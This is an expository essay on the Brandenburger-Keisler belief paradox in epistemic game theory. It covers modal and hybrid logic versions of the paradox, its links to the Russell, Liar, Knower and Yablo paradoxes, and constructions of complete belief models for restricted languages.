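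For Matching Pennies, the construction can start with three types of Ann. Combined with her two strategies, they give her six states. Bob gets one type for each non-empty set of these states, so he has 2⁶ − 1 = 63 types and, with his two strategies, 126 states. Ann's type 1 considers all of Bob's states possible. Her type 2 considers possible exactly the states in which Bob rules out nothing. Her type 3 considers possible exactly the states in which Bob is certain that she has type 2.

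Bob passes his tests because he can assume any set. Ann's three types let her pass tests 1, 2 and 4. D is true only of type 3, who is certain that Bob thinks she has type 2. So in this model "Bob assumes D" is equivalent to "Bob assumes that Ann has type 3", which is true of exactly one of his 63 types. No type of Ann is certain that Bob has that type, so the model fails test 6.

The smaller example is the same construction with one strategy for each player and with four of Bob's seven types left out.

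A modeler could read "Bob assumes that Ann has type 3" without noticing anything paradoxical, because it doesn't refer to wrong assumptions or to Ann's beliefs about Bob. We see the connection with D only when we work out which types think that Bob has ruled them out.

### The theorem in modal logic

Brandenburger and Keisler also state the result in *modal logic*, which studies operators such as "it is necessary that" and "Ann believes that". This version shows that the problem arises even if the players can use only part of first-order logic.

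Brandenburger and Keisler put Ann's and Bob's states into a single set and add two symbols, Uᵃ and Uᵇ, which are true at Ann's states and at Bob's states respectively. The operator □ᵃᵇ stands for what Ann believes about Bob, and ♥ᵃᵇ for what she assumes about him. The operators □ᵇᵃ and ♥ᵇᵃ stand for what Bob believes and assumes about Ann. D is a third symbol, which they stipulate is true where the diagonal formula is true. Since D can also be true at some of Bob's states, they write Uᵃ ∧ D to restrict it to Ann's.

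In this notation, the lemma that Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D becomes ¬□ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃ(Uᵃ ∧ D), which is true at every state of every such model. The list of statements also carries over, and there is a second version that uses only the assumption operator:

| Test | With belief and assumption | With assumption only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uᵃ, Uᵇ | Uᵃ, Uᵇ |
| 2 | ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ | ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ |
| 3 | □ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ | ♥ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ |
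| 4 | □ᵇᵃ□ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ | ♥ᵇᵃ♥ᵃᵇ♥ᵇᵃUᵃ |
| 5 | Uᵃ ∧ D | Uᵃ ∧ D |
| 6 | ♥ᵇᵃ(Uᵃ ∧ D) | ♥ᵇᵃ(Uᵃ ∧ D) |

Every model has a hole in each column. So even if the players can build statements only from Uᵃ, Uᵇ and D, using the usual connectives and the assumption operators, no model is complete for their language.

Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether the reverse restriction would help, where the players' statements can mention what someone believes but not what someone assumes. The players would still have to assume every such statement that is true somewhere. This is stronger than weak completeness, which only requires them to believe it. The list does not answer the question, because it relies on "Bob rules out nothing" and "Bob assumes D", which both use the assumption operator.

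Adding D as a symbol and stipulating where it is true is somewhat unsatisfying, because D ought to follow from what Ann and Bob believe. To evaluate the formula for D, we start at Ann's state, move to the states of Bob that she considers possible, and then check whether he considers the original state possible. Ordinary belief operators can express the first two steps, but they cannot refer back to the starting state.

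Pacuit (2007), in *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox*, approaches the paradox in two ways, one of which uses neighborhood models. These models attach a collection of sets to each state and use those sets, instead of a possibility relation, to interpret modal operators. Pacuit defines a version with separate states for the two players and a language with one operator for belief and another for assumption.

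The other approach, which Pacuit finds more convenient, uses *hybrid logic*. Hybrid logic extends modal logic with nominals, symbols that each name a single state by being true only there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hybrid Logic* compares a nominal with the sentence "It is five o'clock 15 November 2021", which is true at only one time. If the nominal i names Ann's current state, we can express D there as "Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann is not in state i", because Bob believes this about Ann only if he has ruled out i. Hybrid logics can also include an operator that names the current state, so that the same formula expresses D at every state.

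Pacuit then constructs a tableau system for a hybrid logic with quantifiers and shows that the paradox is a theorem. To prove a formula with a tableau, we suppose that it is false and break this supposition into simpler parts until every branch ends in a contradiction. We can therefore derive the impossibility from the rules of the logic, without stipulating separately where D is true.

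## Which paradox this is, and whether it needs two players

Brandenburger and Keisler call their theorem a game-theoretic version of Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. This contradiction refuted the idea that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem refutes a similar idea about beliefs, that every statement true of some state of one player is the assumption of some state of the other.

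### From sets to states

The comparison is easiest to see with a single player, Ann, who has beliefs about her own states. "In state x, Ann considers state z possible" takes the place of "z is a member of set x". A state in which Ann rules out that same state then corresponds to a set that is not a member of itself.

There is no state in which Ann assumes "Ann has ruled out her actual state". In such a state, she would consider possible exactly those states that she rules out when they are actual, so she would consider her actual state possible if and only if she did not.

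Suppose we try to add such a state to a small model. State c1 rules out nothing, and c2 is certain of c1. Only c2 rules itself out, so we add a state c3 that is certain of c2. But c3 rules itself out too, so the statement is now true of both c2 and c3, while c3 assumes only {c2}. If c3 also considers itself possible, it assumes {c2, c3}, but it no longer rules itself out, so the statement is true only of c2 again. The repairs to the two-player model failed in the same way.

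Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem does not use any beliefs Ann may have about her own states, so we need another way to relate her states to each other. We relate a state x of Ann to a state z of Ann if, in x, she thinks that Bob might think she is in z. The diagonal formula D is then true of x exactly when x is not related to itself.

| Russell's paradox | Ann's beliefs about herself | Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs |
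|---|---|---|
| Set x has z as a member | State x considers state z possible | State x considers possible some state of Bob that considers z possible |
| x is not a member of itself | x rules itself out | D: every state of Bob that x considers possible rules out x |
| The set of all sets that are not members of themselves | A state that assumes "Ann has ruled out her actual state" | A state that believes that Bob assumes D |

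Nothing fits the description in the last row of any column.

The comparison is imperfect because completeness does not require anyone to assume a statement that is true nowhere. If every set in a collection were a member of itself, the set of its non-self-members would be empty, and the collection would still lack that set. But if D is true of no state, Russell's argument does not give us a hole, and Brandenburger and Keisler need their other lemma to find one at a simpler statement.

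### Liar or Russell

The verbal version of the paradox is closer to the Liar, the sentence "This sentence is false". Brandenburger and Keisler classify it as a two-player Liar paradox because it calls an assumption "wrong", which is a claim about truth. They classify the formal lemma, that Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D, as a two-player Russell paradox. The lemma is only about which states a player considers possible when in a given state.

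This matters because the two paradoxes call for different responses. The Liar uses only principles about truth that seem obvious, so we have to give up one of them or explain why the sentence has no truth value. Russell's paradox goes away once we accept that a certain set does not exist. The belief theorem is like Russell's paradox in this respect, since we only have to give up the complete model. Someone who thinks the sentence about Ann and Bob is meaningless, as some philosophers think the Liar is, still has no reason to reject the theorem.

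### Reducing the argument to one player

Abramsky and Zvesper make the connection with one-player arguments exact. They chain Ann's possibility relation with Bob's to get a relation between Ann's own states, the one in the last column of the table:

R(x, z) = ∃y [Pᵃ(x, y) ∧ Pᵇ(y, z)].

D(x) is then ¬R(x, x).

Suppose that in state x₀ Ann believes that Bob assumes X. Every state of Bob that she considers possible considers exactly the members of X possible, and she considers at least one such state possible. So x₀ is related by R to exactly the members of X. In other words, if we treat R as a possibility relation of Ann's about herself, x₀ assumes X. Applied to x₀ itself, this gives what Abramsky and Zvesper call the Basic Lemma:

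X is true of x₀ if and only if R(x₀, x₀).

This is the lemma that explained why no repair of the model could work.

The one-player argument behind this goes back to the mathematician F. William Lawvere, who stated it in a very general form in 1969. Suppose each element x of a collection represents a property of the elements, and let g(x, z) be the truth value of "z has the property that x represents". Lawvere's lemma says that if every property has an element that represents it, then every operation α on truth values leaves at least one value unchanged. The proof has three steps:

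1. Let p be the property whose truth value at each z is α(g(z, z)).
2. By assumption, some element x represents p, so p(z) = g(x, z) for every z. In particular, p(x) = g(x, x).
3. By the definition of p, p(x) = α(g(x, x)), which is α(p(x)). So α leaves the value p(x) unchanged.

The operation "not" turns true into false and false into true, so if these are the only truth values, some property has no element that represents it. Cantor's theorem and Russell's paradox are instances of this. Abramsky and Zvesper also list Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem (whether one program can determine if any given program will ever stop).

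The reduction extends to more players. Suppose Ann has beliefs about Bob, Bob about a third player, Carol, and Carol about Ann. Let D₃ be the statement that every chain of possibilities from Ann's actual state through Bob to Carol ends at a state in which Carol rules out Ann's actual state. That is, Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol's assumption about Ann is wrong. Then Ann cannot believe that Bob believes that Carol assumes D₃. Yamada proves this for any number of players.

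In all of these versions, only the last player assumes something, and the players before that only believe. Abramsky and Zvesper explain why. Suppose Bob can assume every statement X about Carol in his language, and Ann can believe every statement about Bob in hers, including "Bob assumes X" for each X. Then for each X, the chained relation from Ann to Carol links some state of Ann to exactly the states of Carol where X is true. They also prove a converse. Suppose no state of Ann believes some statement p about Bob. Give Carol two states, 0 and 1, and let Bob be certain of 1 if p is true of him and certain of 0 if it is not. Bob can assume "Carol is in state 1". But every state of Ann considers possible some Bob of whom p is false, so the chained relation links every state of Ann to 0, and none to 1 alone. Ann therefore needs to be able to believe every such p, but she does not need to be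 able to assume it.

### What the second player contributes

Brandenburger and Keisler consider the problem intrinsically multi-player because a model can always let one player assume every set of the other's states. Abramsky and Zvesper's reduction seems to contradict this view, but I don't think it does.

In Brandenburger and Keisler's models, Ann's beliefs can refer to her own states only through Bob's beliefs, so self-reference requires two players. If a player can have beliefs about her own states directly, one player is enough. Brandenburger and Keisler cite a one-player impossibility result by Huynh and Szentes from 1999.

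With finitely many players, the impossibility also requires a loop of beliefs. Suppose Ann has beliefs about Bob, Bob has beliefs about Carol, and Carol has none about either of them. If Carol has two states and we leave out strategies, Bob needs 2² − 1 = 3 states to assume every non-empty set of hers, and Ann needs 2³ − 1 = 7 to do the same for his. Nobody has beliefs about Ann, so nobody needs more states. If Bob's beliefs were about Ann instead, each increase in one player's states would force an increase in the other's.

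The second player still makes the paradox harder to avoid. In a one-player model, we can reasonably require that Ann never rules out her actual state. "Ann has ruled out her actual state" is then false in every state, so completeness does not require anyone to assume it. The same requirement between players would mean that Bob is never wrong about Ann, but belief models exist partly to describe players who are wrong about each other.

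### Descriptions and the Knower paradox

*Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions* (Holliday and Pacuit 2016, draft) instead traces the trouble to definite descriptions, phrases such as "the strongest proposition that Bob believes" that pick out a proposition without stating it. Ann can accept from a trusted source that the strangest proposition Bob believes is false without knowing which proposition that is. She may even believe the proposition herself, if it is, for example, that the universe has 63 spatial dimensions.

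"Bob's assumption" is a description of this kind, and Holliday and Pacuit argue that others work just as well. Let γ stand for "the strangest proposition that Bob believes", and suppose Ann believes that γ is the proposition that she believes γ is false.

- **If she believes that γ is false,** then, given what she thinks γ is, she believes that she does not believe γ is false. If she is right about her own beliefs, she does not believe it.
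- **If she does not believe that γ is false,** then by introspection she believes that she does not. Given what she thinks γ is, this makes γ false, so she believes that it is false.

This argument doesn't depend on Bob's beliefs, and γ could just as well describe something Ann believes. Denying that Bob has a strongest belief doesn't help either, because we can use his strangest or boldest one instead.

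Holliday and Pacuit connect this with the Knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It concerns the sentence "Nobody knows that this sentence is true". If somebody knew it, it would be true, because nobody can know a falsehood, and so nobody would know it. This contradiction proves that nobody knows it, which is what the sentence states. But then we know the sentence, because we have proved it, and this contradicts what we proved.

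In a version of the Knower paradox about belief, the sentence is "Ann does not believe that this sentence is true". Holliday and Pacuit's logic has no sentences that refer to themselves, but a description can replace the self-reference. For example, the strangest proposition that Ann believes is that she does not believe the strangest proposition that she believes. The derivations differ in one step, where the Knower argument relies on our knowing what we have proved, while Holliday and Pacuit rely on Ann noticing that she lacks a belief.

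Donahue (2017), in *Comments on 'Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions'*, doubts that descriptions are central, because the same contradiction arises without them. Ann only has to believe something of the form "p is true if and only if I believe that p is false". In Matching Pennies, she might believe that Bob can read her mind and shows heads if and only if she believes he won't. If she believes he won't show heads, she infers from his policy that she has no such belief, and if she is right about that, she has none. If she has no such belief, she notices this and infers that he won't show heads, so she believes it after all. Bob could really have this policy, since he can show tails if Ann is unsure what he will do.

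Donahue suggests that we could either accept that players who satisfy strong enough conditions cannot believe certain propositions, or question the conditions. Every version of the argument assumes two of these conditions: Ann is right whenever she believes that she lacks a belief, and she notices whenever she lacks one.

Donahue's example makes it hard to blame the paradox on descriptions in particular. But neither argument explains Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem, because both need conditions on what Ann believes about her own beliefs, and the theorem does not. Without those conditions, Ann could believe that γ is false while wrongly believing that she does not believe this, and there would be no contradiction. The original argument works without them because "assumes" requires Bob's possibilities to match D exactly. "The strangest proposition that Bob believes" does not require this,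 so Holliday and Pacuit have to get the contradiction from introspection.

### Moore's paradox

The same difference separates the theorem from Moore's paradox. "It is raining but I don't believe it" can be true, but it is absurd to assert. To believe it, Ann would have to believe both that it is raining and that she does not believe it is raining. If she is aware of what she believes, these beliefs are inconsistent.

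Yamada shows that the inconsistency depends on this awareness. Suppose there are two states, w1 and w2, and it rains only in w2. In each state, Ann considers only the other one possible. In w2 she therefore believes that it is not raining, although it is. In w1 she is certain of w2, so she believes "It is raining but I don't believe it". This belief is false, since it is dry in w1, but her beliefs are consistent. No such model exists for "Bob assumes D".

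Yamada nevertheless counts "Bob assumes D" as Moorean in a generalized sense, because it is equivalent to "Bob assumes D, and Ann does not believe that he does". This similarity is weak, because every statement Ann can never believe is Moorean in this sense. Adding "and Ann does not believe it" to such a statement never changes whether it is true. Yamada also traces the impossibility to a different mechanism, the diagonal argument.

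Moore's sentence would not create a hole in a belief model, because completeness only requires Ann to assume statements about Bob's state. The sentence's closest counterpart in Matching Pennies, "Bob shows heads but Ann doesn't believe it", depends on Ann's actual state as well as Bob's.

### Versions modeled on Yablo's paradox

All of these paradoxes seem to involve some kind of self-reference. In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo published one that was meant to avoid it. It consists of an infinite list of sentences, each of which states that all the later ones are untrue. If the first is true, then the second and all those after it are untrue. But if all those after the second are untrue, the second is true. So the first sentence cannot be true, and by the same reasoning neither can any other. Yet if none of them is true, each correctly states that all the later ones are untrue, so they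 are all true, which is a contradiction.

*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (Karimi, 2018) applies this pattern to Ann and Bob at an infinite series of times. At each time, Ann believes that Bob assumes that D will be true of her at every later time. This is impossible. By the Basic Lemma, what Ann believes Bob assumes about her is true exactly when D is false of her, so at each time D is false if and only if it is true at every later time. "D is false now" therefore behaves like a sentence in Yablo's list.

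Baskent (2018), in *A Yabloesque paradox in epistemic game theory*, uses an infinite line of players, each with beliefs only about those further back. For each player n, Aₙ is the statement that, for every later player k, n believes that, for every player l after k, k assumes that Aₗ is false. Baskent argues that these statements have no model in classical logic, and constructs one in a logic that allows contradictions.

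However, they do have a classical model. Give every player n three states, tₙ, gₙ and bₙ:

| State of player n | Considers possible, for each later player k | Is Aₙ true? |
|---|---|---|
| tₙ | gₖ | yes |
| gₙ | gₖ and bₖ | no |
| bₙ | bₖ | no |

In gₖ, player k considers possible exactly the states of each later player l in which Aₗ is false, so k assumes that Aₗ is false. In tₙ, player n is certain that every later player k is in gₖ, which makes Aₙ true. In gₙ and bₙ, player n considers bₖ possible, and in bₖ player k rules out gₗ and so does not assume that Aₗ is false. If each player n is in tₙ, all the statements are true. Baskent's proof mistakenly treats what holds at the states player n considers possible as if it held at every state of the later players.

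An infinite line of players creates a different problem, even without a loop. Suppose every player has at least two states and can assume every non-empty set of the next player's states. Then each player has more states than the next, so the number of states decreases forever along the line. This is impossible even for infinite numbers, because any collection of sizes has a smallest member.

Whether Karimi's version avoids self-reference depends partly on a dispute about Yablo's original. Baskent reports that Graham Priest argues Yablo's list is circular and that Roy Sorensen disagrees. Karimi's version removes the direct self-reference, since no statement is about its own time. But a single formula describes all the times, and at each time the beliefs still form a loop from Ann to Bob and back to Ann.

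### Whether the players have the analyst's tools

Brandenburger and Keisler interpret their theorem to mean that if the players have the analyst's tools, there are statements the players can think about but cannot assume. They call this "a kind of basic limitation in the analysis of games".

Ann cannot believe "Bob assumes D" in any belief model. She also never assumes "Bob plays L" in the small model of Matching Pennies, but this is a limit of that particular model, since logic allows her to assume it in a larger one.

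One reply is that the players need not have the analyst's language. A biologist can use equations a bird could not understand to describe how it forages, and an analyst can use first-order logic to describe players without supposing that they use it. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a limit on all players. It is less convincing when the players are game theorists, or when the analyst wants to know what they would do if they could reason about the game as well as the analyst.

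For the reply to work, we also have to take away more than advanced logic from the players. As Abramsky and Zvesper point out, the negation of D uses only "and" and "some": there is some state of Bob that Ann considers possible and in which he considers her state possible. To express D, the players only need to add "not". We could instead stop Ann from thinking about what Bob assumes, but then she could not think about some ordinary beliefs, such as Bob having no idea what she will do.

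Brandenburger and Keisler show that some models are complete for the language that remains when "not" is removed. In every such model, the players can express the negation of D but not D itself. Bob can express "Ann considers it possible that I am right about her" but not "Ann believes that I am wrong about her", although the analyst can still state both.

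## Building models that are complete for a limited set of statements

Brandenburger and Keisler get a complete model by taking away the word "not". We could instead take away "assumes", restrict the sets that players can assume, change the logic, or let the players' beliefs be probabilities. The players lose something different with each option.

### Removing "not"

The *positive language* starts from basic statements such as "Bob plays L", "these two states of Ann have the same type" and "Ann considers this state of Bob possible". Players can combine statements with "and", "or", "every" and "some", or say that someone believes or assumes a statement already built. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that if each player has finitely or countably many strategies, some model with countably many states is complete for its positive language.

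In Matching Pennies, the players at first lose little by doing without "not". "Bob does not show heads" means "Bob shows tails". "Ann does not believe that Bob shows heads" means that she considers possible some state in which he shows tails. With finitely many strategies, we can always move "not" inward through the belief operators like this until it applies to a strategy, and then replace the negated strategy with a list of the others. So the positive language covers everything the players can say about strategies, beliefs about strategies, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on to any finite depth.

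In the model for Matching Pennies, heads is 0 and tails is 1. Each player's types are the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which together form the Cantor space. A state is a strategy followed by a type, so it is also an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Two sequences are close if they agree on a long initial stretch.

The players will be able to assume only *compact* sets of states. Here, a set is compact if it contains every sequence that its members come arbitrarily close to. For example, the sequences with exactly one 1 do not form a compact set, because 1000…, 0100…, 0010… and so on come arbitrarily close to 0000…, which is not one of them. Adding 0000… makes the set compact.

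We now need to decide which compact set each type assumes. Every non-empty compact set must have a type that assumes it, and types that are close must assume sets that are close. Brandenburger and Keisler rely on a standard theorem for this, but in Matching Pennies we can write down a rule:

1. List all finite strings of 0s and 1s, starting with the empty string and putting shorter strings first.
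2. Read a type two digits at a time. The first pair is an instruction about the first string in the list, the second pair is about the second string, and so on.
3. The pair 00 means "only 0 can follow this string", 01 means "only 1 can follow it", and 10 and 11 both mean "either can follow it".
4. The type considers possible exactly those states of the other player that fit all the instructions.

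Some state always fits, because every instruction allows at least one next digit. To find a type that assumes a given compact set, we take each string that begins some member of the set and allow exactly the digits that follow it in the members that begin with it.

The type 1111… considers every state possible. Ann's type 00111… assumes "Bob plays L", which was a hole in the earlier infinite models. A set with one member is compact, so for each of Bob's states, Ann also has a type that is certain of it.

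Brandenburger and Keisler then check that every positive statement defines a compact set. If a state x rules out a state y, it does so through an instruction at some finite place in x, so every state close enough to x also rules out every state close enough to y. The possibility relations are therefore compact. Applying "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes" to compact sets produces compact sets, so the model is complete for the positive language. The model has uncountably many states, but by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem it has a countable part that is also complete.

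Negating a statement can turn a compact set into one that is not compact, so there are some ordinary statements that the players cannot think. For example, Bob's type 1111… rules out nothing. If we change one pair of its digits to 00, the new type rules something out, but it agrees with 1111… up to that pair, which can be as far along the sequence as we like. The types of Bob that rule something out therefore come arbitrarily close to one that does not, so they do not form a compact set. As a result, Ann can think that Bob rules out nothing, but she cannot think that he rules out something.

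### Where the paradox goes

The negation of D is a positive statement, so it defines a compact set.

The model must fail at least one of the six tests. It passes tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 because they only require someone who believes a statement that is true at some state, and in this model someone is certain of each state. It passes test 1 because the set of all states is compact. It therefore fails test 5, which means that D is true at some state and nobody assumes it. Since the players can assume every non-empty compact set, the set of states where D is true is not compact.

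The set of states where D is true is open but not closed. If D is true at a state, it is true at all sufficiently close states, but there is at least one state where D is false that has states arbitrarily close to it where D is true.

Matching Pennies has such states. Every instruction in Ann's type 0000… is "only 0 can follow", so this type is certain that Bob shows heads and has type 0000…. Bob's type 0000… is certain of the same thing about Ann. If both show heads and have these types, they are right about each other, and D is false of Ann.

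We can change one digit of Ann's type without changing her beliefs if the digit belongs to an instruction about a string that contains a 1, because she has already ruled out every state of Bob that contains a 1. But the Bob she considers possible is certain that her type is 0000…, so after the change he is wrong about her and D is true. The changed digit can be as far along the sequence as we like.

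Abramsky and Zvesper use Lawvere's lemma to explain why a model can be complete for a limited set of statements. The lemma leads to a contradiction only if the players can express an operation that changes every truth value. There are four operations on "true" and "false": keep the value, swap it, always return "true" and always return "false". Only swapping changes both values, and the players cannot express it without "not".

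### Removing "assumes"

Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether a model can be complete if the players can use "not" but cannot use "assumes". In the modal version, the players build statements from Uᵃ, Uᵇ and D with the usual connectives and the belief operators.

The earlier model with two states for each player, in which D is false of both of Ann's states, is complete for this language. In a1, Ann rules out none of Bob's states, and in a2 she is certain that his state is b2. Likewise, Bob rules out none of Ann's states in b1, and in b2 he is certain that her state is a2. D with the players' roles swapped is also false of both of Bob's states, so the language cannot distinguish a1 from a2, or b1 from b2. The only non-empty set of Bob's states that it can define is {b1, b2}, which Ann assumes in a1, and the only one of Ann's is {a1, a2}, which Bob assumes in b1. The answer to the question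 is therefore yes, but only because the players can say almost nothing in this language.

This no longer works if D is true of at least one state of each player. In the modal version, D is also a statement about Bob, "Bob believes that Ann's assumption is wrong". A complete model would then need a state x of Ann that assumes D about Bob, and a state y of Bob that assumes D about Ann. They cannot both exist:

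1. Take any Bob that x considers possible. D is true of him, so he considers possible only Anns who rule him out. Since x does not rule him out, he rules out x. This holds for every Bob that x considers possible, so D is true of x.
2. By the same reasoning, D is true of y.
3. Since x assumes D about Bob, x considers y possible. Since y assumes D about Ann, y considers x possible.
4. But D is true of x, so y must rule out x, which is a contradiction.

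Once we add strategies to the language, D has to be true of some Ann and some Bob. In a complete model of Matching Pennies, some type of Bob assumes "Ann shows heads", so some type of Ann assumes "Bob believes that Ann shows heads". If an Ann of this type shows tails, every Bob she considers possible has ruled her out, so D is true of her. The same argument gives a Bob of whom D is true. So no model of Matching Pennies is complete for a language with strategies, belief, "not" and D, even if the language does not include "assumes".

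The players therefore have to give up D too. *Playing with Information* (Zvesper, 2010) proves that complete models then exist for any game, even if the players can join infinitely many statements with "and". Zvesper and Pacuit had already proved this for finite statements. When there are finitely many strategies, the positive language already covers the finite statements, so the result mainly adds the infinite ones. These include common belief, where both players believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end.

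The model in Zvesper's proof consists of statements:

1. A state is a set of statements that can all be true together, and that is as large as possible.
2. One state considers another possible if, for every statement φ in the second, the first contains "φ is possible".
3. To find a Bob who assumes φ about Ann, take every statement that is compatible with φ. For each one, choose a model with an Ann of whom both it and φ are true.
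4. Put these models side by side and add a new Bob who considers exactly the chosen Anns possible. The statements that are true of him form the state we need.

Adding the new Bob does not change what is true of the chosen Anns, because none of their beliefs lead to him. If the players could express D or "assumes", adding him could change which statements are true elsewhere.

Zvesper conjectures that complete models also exist if we add the operator from hybrid logic that names the current state. But this language can express D about both players, so the argument with x and y refutes the conjecture. We do not need strategies for this, because Zvesper's definition of completeness also requires states in which a player assumes a contradiction. A player in such a state considers nothing possible, so D is trivially true of the state.

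The two languages leave different gaps:

| Statement | Positive language | Zvesper's language |
|---|---|---|
| Bob considers both of Ann's strategies possible | yes | yes |
| Bob assumes that Ann shows heads | yes | no |
| Bob rules out nothing | yes | no |
| Bob rules out something | no | no |
| Ann considers it possible that Bob's assumption is right | yes | no |
| D: Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong | no | no |
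| At some level, Bob's beliefs about beliefs stop pointing to heads | no | yes |

The last statement is true if "Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob believes…", ending in someone showing heads, is false at some depth. In the model with compact sets, Bobs for whom this first fails at deeper and deeper levels come arbitrarily close to a Bob for whom it never fails. The Bobs for whom the last statement is true therefore do not form a compact set, so Ann cannot assume the statement.

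### Restricting the sets that players can assume

Abramsky and Zvesper start from sets of states instead of statements. They choose which sets to permit, then look for a model in which each player's types correspond one-to-one with the permitted sets of the other player's states. Any such model is complete for the permitted sets.

They build it in levels. At level 0, each player has a single type with no particular beliefs. At each further level, a player has one type for every permitted set of the other player's states from the level before. In Matching Pennies, if we permit every non-empty set at the finite levels, the numbers are:

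| Level | Types of each player | States of each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 63 | 126 |
| 3 | about 8.5 × 10³⁷ | twice as many |

Of the three types at level 1, one considers only heads possible, one only tails, and one both. The types at level 2 also specify which level-1 types are paired with each choice. Every type therefore has a less detailed version at the level below, and an infinite sequence of mutually consistent versions fully describes a player's beliefs at all finite levels. Whether the construction can stop there depends on which sets are permitted.

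Abramsky and Zvesper give three examples. The first, which we saw earlier, permits only sets smaller than some fixed infinite size. Even if we permit only finite sets, the construction has to continue past the finite levels through a second infinite series of levels. If a set is smaller than the fixed size, the set of types that believe it must be too, so the fixed size has to be larger than the number of subsets of any smaller set. The set of all of Bob's states is too large for Ann to assume, so the model fails the first of the six tests.

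The second example uses Stone spaces, which are compact spaces where any two points differ on some yes-or-no question whose answer is the same for all nearby points. The permitted sets are the compact ones, and the construction is complete after the finite levels. The result is close to Brandenburger and Keisler's model, except that each compact set has exactly one type. In the model with digits, we could change Ann's type without changing any of her beliefs.

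For the third example, Abramsky and Zvesper use algebraic lattices, which come from the study of recursive computer programs. The states are ordered by how much information they contain. In one version, a player who considers a state possible must also consider every less informative state possible, and in another, every more informative one. Either way, a player often cannot consider just one state possible.

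All three collections allow "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but none allows "not" in general. In the lattices, we sometimes have to add the less or more informative states to the result.

### Changing the logic or the set theory

We could also keep "not" but change its meaning. *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (2015) offers models that solve the paradox in paraconsistent logic and in non-well-founded set theory.

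In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction does not imply every other statement, so a statement and its negation can both be true without making the logic useless. Topology provides a natural way to interpret such logics, as Başkent notes in *Some Non-Classical Methods in Epistemic Logic and Games* (2012). In one standard version, the states where a statement is true always form a closed set. Its negation is true at all the other states and at any state they come arbitrarily close to, so both are true on the boundary of that set.

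We can apply this to the model with compact sets. Let D* be the new negation of "Ann considers it possible that Bob's assumption is right". D* is true wherever D is true, and also on the boundary of D. Because D* defines a compact set, Bob assumes D* in one of his states, and Ann has a state in which she is certain that Bob is in that state.

By Abramsky and Zvesper's Basic Lemma, what this Ann believes Bob assumes about her is true exactly when D is false of her. So D* is true of her exactly when D is false. If D were true of her, D* would be true as well, which is a contradiction. So D is false and D* is true. This puts her on the border, where "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" and its negation are both true in the new sense.

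This model satisfies the sentence that no ordinary model can satisfy, but its players can no longer rule something out by negating it. If Bob assumes D*, he still considers possible some versions of Ann for whom the negation of D* is also true. In ordinary terms, he assumes a set slightly larger than D.

*Non-well-founded* set theory allows sets to contain themselves or each other, which ordinary set theory forbids. This is convenient because each type can then be the set of states that a player of that type considers possible. For example, Ann's type s can be the set whose only member is "Bob shows heads and has type t", where t is the set whose only member is "Ann shows heads and has type s". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Non-wellfounded Set Theory* discusses type spaces because they capture an infinite hierarchy of beliefs in one structure.

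However, we can already describe circular beliefs with an ordinary possibility relation, as we did with the type 0000…. Cantor's theorem remains true in the standard versions of non-well-founded set theory, so the players still cannot assume every set, and we have to restrict the language or the sets here too.

Zvesper describes a closer connection between completeness and set theory. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag proved that, in a non-well-founded setting, for every statement of infinitary modal logic there is a set whose members are exactly the sets that satisfy it. This resembles Zvesper's theorem, with sets in place of states. The statement behind Russell's paradox, "this set is not a member of itself", does not cause a contradiction because modal logic cannot express it.

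### Using probabilities

The last option is to use type structures, where beliefs are probabilities. Three notions of a model that contains "all possible beliefs" are common in this literature, and Brandenburger and Keisler distinguish them as follows:

- A *universal* model is built up from beliefs about some basic uncertainty, such as the other player's strategy, then beliefs about these beliefs, and so on. It exists if the beliefs at some level determine those at all later levels.
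- A *complete* model has a type for every permitted belief about the other player's states.
- A *terminal* model has room for every other model of the same kind. Each of them maps into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs.

The model with digits is complete for compact sets but not terminal, because its duplicate types often allow more than one way to map another model into it.

Siniscalchi describes how Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel constructed a universal type space in 1993. Suppose Ann's first-order belief gives a probability of 0.7 to Bob showing heads. Her second-order belief assigns probabilities to combinations of Bob's choice and his belief about her choice. The two beliefs agree if the combinations in which he shows heads have a total probability of 0.7. A hierarchy of beliefs is *coherent* if every level agrees with the one before it in this way.

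Brandenburger and Dekel prove that each coherent hierarchy corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over Bob's choice and his whole hierarchy. This distribution may give some probability to Bob's beliefs being incoherent, so they keep only the hierarchies in which the player is coherent, is certain that the other player is coherent, is certain that the other player is certain of this, and so on. The remaining hierarchies are the types of a model that is universal, complete and terminal.

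*Exploiting Belief Bases* (2019) points out that constructions of this kind have to define each level before the next. This applies to both the probabilistic model that Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir published in 1985 and the models without probabilities by Ronald Fagin and colleagues.

Mertens and Zamir had assumed that the space of basic uncertainty is compact. In 1998 Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet constructed a terminal model without any topological assumptions. Players in their model assign probabilities only to *measurable* sets, which the modeler specifies and which need not include every set.

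In the same year, Heifetz and Samet proved that no terminal model exists for knowledge, where in each state a player considers some states possible and rules out the rest. Martin Meier extended this result to more general possibility relations in 2005. However, also in 2005, Thomas Mariotti, Meier and Michele Piccione showed that a universal, complete and terminal model does exist for possibility relations under topological restrictions.

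Meier found the same pattern within probability theory in 2006, so the important difference is not between probability and possibility. He used probabilities that only have to add up over finitely many sets. A terminal model exists if players assign these probabilities to a suitably limited collection of sets, but not if they have to assign one to every set.

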